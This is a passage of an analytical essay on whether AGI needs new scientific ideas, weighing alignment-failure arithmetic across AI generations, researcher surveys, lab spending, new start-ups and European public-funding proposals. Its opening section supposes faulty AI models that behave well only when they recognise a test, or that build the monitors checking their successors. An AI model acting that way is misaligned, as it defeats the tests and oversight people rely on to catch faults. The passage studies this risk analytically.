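
Clark gives a simple reason for wanting such a theory before AI systems build their own successors. If an alignment method works with probability 0.999 in each generation, the chance that it has worked in every one of n generations is

0.999ⁿ

This chance is about 95 per cent after 50 generations and 61 per cent after 500. For it to be 99 per cent after 500 generations, the method could fail only about once in 50,000 generations.

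The calculation assumes that failures are independent. If 99.9 per cent is instead our confidence that the method is sound in principle, all generations succeed or fail together, and the chance of success stays at 99.9 per cent regardless of their number. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, which may be too optimistic, since Clark worries that today's methods will break when systems become smarter than their supervisors. If the failure rate grew by 1 per cent with each generation, the chance of unbroken success would be 94 per cent after 50 generations and less than one in a million after 500. Five hundred generations would take more than 40 years at one a month, or 16 months at one a day.

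The most important assumption is that nobody repairs anything. Suppose that a sound generation produces a faulty one with probability ε, and that developers find and repair a faulty one with probability r before it builds the next. In the long run, the share of sound generations settles at

r/(r + ε)

With ε = 0.001, this is 99.8 per cent if developers repair half of the faulty generations, and 91 per cent if they repair only one in a hundred. Even modest repair therefore prevents the decline in Clark's example, but a single faulty generation could do serious harm before anyone caught it.

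This is the best mathematical argument for the engineering view, and it depends on r. If faulty models behave well whenever they recognise a test, or if they build the monitors that check their successors, r could fall close to zero. At r = 0.0001, only 9 per cent of generations would be sound in the long run.

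## What surveys, spending and careers show

No experiment has yet settled whether AGI needs another discovery. Surveys record what researchers expect, and people's spending and job changes give some idea of how firmly they believe it.

### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report by 24 experienced researchers on the future of AI research. The AAAI also surveyed its wider community (AAAI, 2025). According to TechSpot, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. The question covered all current AI approaches, not only language models.

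Of the survey's 475 respondents, two thirds worked mainly in universities, 19 per cent worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If the share for AGI was in the same range, the 76 per cent figure is based on answers from between 150 and 260 people. The sampling error would then be 5 to 7 percentage points, which is too small to overturn the majority.

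The bigger problem is that the headline figure doesn't show what people at the leading laboratories thought. Even if every corporate researcher who took part had expected scaling to succeed, the overall share who disagreed could still have been 76 per cent, provided that 94 per cent of the other respondents disagreed.

The question's wording also limits what the result shows. Someone who expects AGI to come from larger models plus a steady supply of ordinary new ideas, as de Freitas did in 2022, could have answered "unlikely". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says optimists expect to carry out the current paradigm at sufficient scale, with "incremental architectural improvements along the way". A question about scaling can't separate these optimists from people who think the field needs a revolution, so the result counts against the sufficiency reading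 but hardly bears on the routine reading.

Of the respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 per cent thought that symbolic techniques, which manipulate explicit symbols by fixed rules, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. That answer is now hard to interpret, because it is unclear whether a neural network that writes its own programs, as the best ARC-AGI-3 agents do, counts as half symbolic, entirely symbolic or not symbolic at all.

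### How quickly the answers age

The AAAI panel worked from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025, and OpenAI released o1 midway through, so respondents had at most a few months' experience with reasoning models. They also answered long before Astra's mathematical results.

In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither defined the term. If Huang and Brockman are right, improved versions of current methods produced AGI about eighteen months after most AAAI respondents called this unlikely. Under a stricter definition, the respondents could still be right.

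A survey is better if it defines AGI first, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) does. It reports answers given between 20 April and 11 May by a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

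The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert puts the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25 per cent, by 2050 at 50 per cent and by 2065 at 75 per cent. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives overall chances of roughly 20, 40 and 60 per cent.

These dates are much later than the ones executives give, but they don't show that the experts think an idea is missing. Engineering alone could take decades to produce AI that beats the best tenth of professionals in every office occupation at an acceptable price.

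The panel's record also suggests that its experts underestimate AI progress. The table compares three median forecasts with later events. The programming forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems, comes from Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025).

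| Median expert's forecast | Made in | Later event |
|---|---|---|
| 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030 | Late 2025 | GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Software tasks of 3.4 hours, with 80% success, by the end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | A Claude Mythos preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed |
| 60% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 2025 | A proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

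The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. The test had only 15 problems, as a reader noted under the institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five, and four earlier models had solved three between them. Still, all three events came sooner than the experts expected, so their late dates for AGI deserve somewhat less weight. The forecasting errors don't show whether the faster progress came from scale or from new ideas.

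Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey that addresses the subject indirectly. In it, 51 per cent of AI researchers said that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, and 24 per cent disagreed. If the same people had answered the AAAI survey, at least 27 per cent of them would have expected AGI but doubted that scaling would produce it. Those two views are consistent, and LeCun holds a similar position.

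The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 experts about 2035, and 46 per cent expected the ability to develop frontier AI to stay with a few actors, while 54 per cent expected it to spread to dozens. CFR thinks this probably reflects a division between people who expect scaling to keep frontier AI expensive and people who expect breakthroughs to make it cheap. The inference is loose, because years of ordinary cost reductions could also spread the technology.

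*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Some may think current methods will soon produce something dangerous, and others may think alignment needs more time. Researchers could hold either opinion without having a view on whether AGI needs a new idea.

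### Why laboratories and universities disagree

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted 25 interviews in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked whether there was a clear path to AI that automates AI research, a narrower goal than AGI. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a path of small improvements. Academics were more divided, and several saw obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome.

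There were exceptions. One professor described the work ahead as "essentially a humongous search" through design choices and saw no obstacle to automating what a PhD student does. A PhD student objected that nobody can reliably recognise a paradigm-shifting idea in advance, so it is hard to train a model to produce one.

The company researchers said that they had watched one sceptical argument after another fail. Their direct experience of the newest models is a good reason to take them seriously. But interviewees also mentioned that believers tend to leave universities for the laboratories, and this alone could produce much of the divide. Suppose that 1,000 researchers are evenly split, and that none of them learns anything new or changes their mind. If 40 per cent of the believers but only 10 per cent of the sceptics take laboratory jobs, the laboratories will employ 200 believers and 50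 sceptics, while 300 believers and 450 sceptics stay behind. Belief will then be 80 per cent in the laboratories and 40 per cent outside.

Incentives push companies and academics further apart. Companies have to impress investors. In academia, one professor said, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." Another academic said that colleagues might call anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion "a bit of a crackpot".

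Only 25 of the 182 people invited to the study agreed to take part. Many came from research on self-improving AI or through personal contacts, so the proportions can't be applied to the whole field, and the reasons participants gave are more useful than the counts.

### What the data centres reveal

Spending should be better evidence than survey answers because mistakes cost money. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* reports that in January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced a $100 billion investment in American data centres, and that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year. These companies may consider the science finished, but the spending alone doesn't show that they do.

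But spending on chips can also support research, because the same chips can serve customers, train the next model and run experiments. The announced totals do not separate these uses. Particle physicists also spend heavily on magnets and tunnels, which does not mean their science is finished.

Bayes' rule shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose that an executive who thinks known methods are enough would build data centres with a probability of 95 per cent. One who thinks an idea is missing might still build them with a probability of 80 per cent, because current products sell and experiments need chips. Learning that a company is building multiplies the odds that its chief believes in known methods by

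0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19

Someone who started at 50 per cent should now be at 54 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but the evidence is weak as long as both kinds of executive would probably build.

Data on how companies use the chips they reserve for research would be more informative, but little is public. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months, which means it started at 1 per cent or less. OpenAI evidently relies much more on AI for its research programming than it did, but the figure doesn't show whether the experiments are daring or routine, since an agent can write code for both equally easily.

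A company that kept its best model from customers to use it for research would be giving up revenue. That would show it thought there was something valuable left to find, though it might also be hiding the model from competitors. Ten of the people Field and colleagues interviewed described this trade-off between selling a model and using it for research. One, who had left a frontier company, suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use.

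### New companies and changed jobs

Several well-known researchers have started companies to pursue a different method. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised about three billion dollars within a year without a product to sell. LeCun left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, which works on models of the physical world. Sara Hooker, who had led research at the language-model company Cohere, co-founded Adaption Labs to build systems that keep adapting as they are used, a goal close to continual learning.

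These founders have given up safe positions, so they probably mean what they say. Their investors need much less conviction. If a successful bet returns M times the money and a failed one returns nothing, an investor breaks even when the chance of success is

p = 1/M

An investor who hopes for a fiftyfold return can accept a 2 per cent chance of success. The investment in these companies therefore shows that wealthy people think it possible, but not necessarily likely, that the leading laboratories are missing something.

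Other founders aim to automate the search for better methods. Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI architectures, according to Axios. Khosla Ventures and Radical Ventures led the funding, and Google, which Dean had just left, is providing backing and computing power. Richard Socher's Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for self-improving AI. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI.

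Google announced in August 2026 that Dean was leaving and that Hassabis would become chief scientist of Alphabet. People change jobs for many private reasons, so these moves are weaker evidence than Google's decision to provide money and chips to a start-up whose first job is to redesign AI architectures. Google would have little reason to do that if it thought only engineering remained.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, made the opposite choice. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reports that Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Resigning over this danger suggests that Coxon thinks the companies could succeed, but not that the method they need already exists.

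Researchers have followed the same fashion. Chen and colleagues found 16 papers on recursive self-improvement posted to a large preprint server in the first half of 2026, 51 in September, and 55 in the first seventeen days of October. The daily rate in October was more than thirty times that of the first half of the year. This increase is much better evidence of where researchers expect attention and jobs than of whether the approach works.

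### Answered, unaffordable or unfashionable

While companies recruit, some academics think their field is shrinking. Roth estimates, without having counted, that easily half of AI papers now present a set of prompts that makes a language model do one more human task. He describes his own subject, natural language processing, as hollowed out and replaced by "three LLMs in a trenchcoat". Older topics such as parsing sentences have been left to computational linguistics.

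Roth was responding to *Why I love AI*, a September 2026 article by the researcher Mike Cook. As Roth recounts it, Cook also considers modern AI research dead and feels left behind. Cook defines AI as the attempt to make computers do what they can't yet do, so a topic leaves the field once computers can do it. Roth thinks the choice of topics has always depended more on what businesses and governments value.

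Their complaints would support the completion claim only if researchers had abandoned the old topics because they had answered the questions. Sometimes they have, but a question can also become too expensive to study, or work on it can stop leading to jobs and publications. The number of papers falls in all three cases. More computing power would let researchers return to a question that had become too expensive, and different reviewers might let them return to one that had gone out of fashion. An answered question should stay closed unless the answer was wrong, as it was for the supposed n log n limit.

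Almost no university can afford to test whether a rival design would beat the transformer at frontier scale. AAAI's report says researchers increasingly work in companies because the hardware is easier to get there. The Centre for Future Generations calculated in early 2025 that the European Union's spending limit for one of its "AI factories" would buy about 5,000 leading chips, while private companies were building clusters of more than 100,000.

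Formal reasoning, which guarantees that each conclusion follows from its premises, is a better example of an unfashionable subject. AAAI's panel calls it "considerably less in vogue" than generative AI, although engineers use it to verify chips and software. Vakde trained a puzzle-solving model for 67 cents, so a lack of money isn't always what holds back unfashionable work.

Narayanan partly blames benchmarks for the narrowing. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he says that they let reviewers judge a paper quickly by whether it beats the best score, but leave researchers "searching under streetlights". He was surprised that work on continual learning, one of the field's best-known open problems, concentrates on preventing forgetting. People who sleep on a problem often return with a better way of thinking about it, but he found little research on giving models this ability.

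He expects much of the remaining work to be evaluation, which he suggests might deserve half of a conference like ICML, though he admits he is guessing. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability is measured separately partly because accuracy doesn't show whether an agent succeeds consistently. An agent with 70 per cent accuracy might always succeed on the same 70 per cent of tasks, so a company could use it for those. Or it might have a 70 per cent chance on every task, so it would complete any given task five times in a row only 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent, of the time.

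People who say the science is finished could describe most of this as engineering, and Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that much of the remaining work lies outside the laboratory. But Narayanan doesn't think the science is finished. He says we lack clear tests for creativity in machines because we don't understand creativity well enough in people.

### What a public funder should buy

Governments could pay for research that universities can't afford and companies don't want to do. The best-known proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory that twelve European countries founded in 1954. Hoos and Irgens, who lead the European research confederation CAIRNE, want a single research centre, independent of industry, with public money guaranteed by treaty and visiting scientists from all over Europe who later return home.

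Their main argument is political: they want Europe to depend less on American technology companies. But the institution they describe is designed for open-ended science, and buying chips that will soon be out of date doesn't require a treaty lasting decades. They complain that the European Commission has used the name for other things, including its AI gigafactories, which are large computing centres. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven of these for about €30 billion.

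The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, makes the scientific case more directly, describing making advanced AI safe and reliable as "uncharted scientific territory". It calls for fundamental research on interpretability and reliability. The proposed budget of €30 to 35 billion over three years is close to the cost of the gigafactories. The think tank wants several ambitious projects to run in parallel because it expects many to fail.

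The two proposals differ on how to organise the search. Hoos and Irgens want to concentrate people and equipment in one place, as CERN does. The think tank would follow ARPA, the American agency behind the ARPANET, whose programme managers pay outside teams, and would add permanent staff for work that needs close collaboration or secrecy. CERN's physicists mostly agreed on which machine they needed, but if nobody knows which idea is missing, ARPA's more varied approach seems the better model.

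A funder that accepted the claim that only engineering remains would buy computing capacity, help hospitals and factories adopt existing models, and pay for safety testing and accident investigation. It would sign contracts with delivery dates and stop funding long searches for alternatives to the transformer. The gigafactories are close to what such a funder would buy, although researchers could also use them for experiments.

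A funder who is unsure can insure itself fairly cheaply. Five per cent of €30 billion would pay for 150 projects at €10 million each. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of finding an important new method, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78 per cent

If the completion claim proved true, the funder would have lost a twentieth of its computing budget. The projects would have to be substantially different, because 150 teams that shared a mistaken assumption could all fail. They would also need computing time at the gigafactories, since €10 million won't pay for a test at frontier scale.
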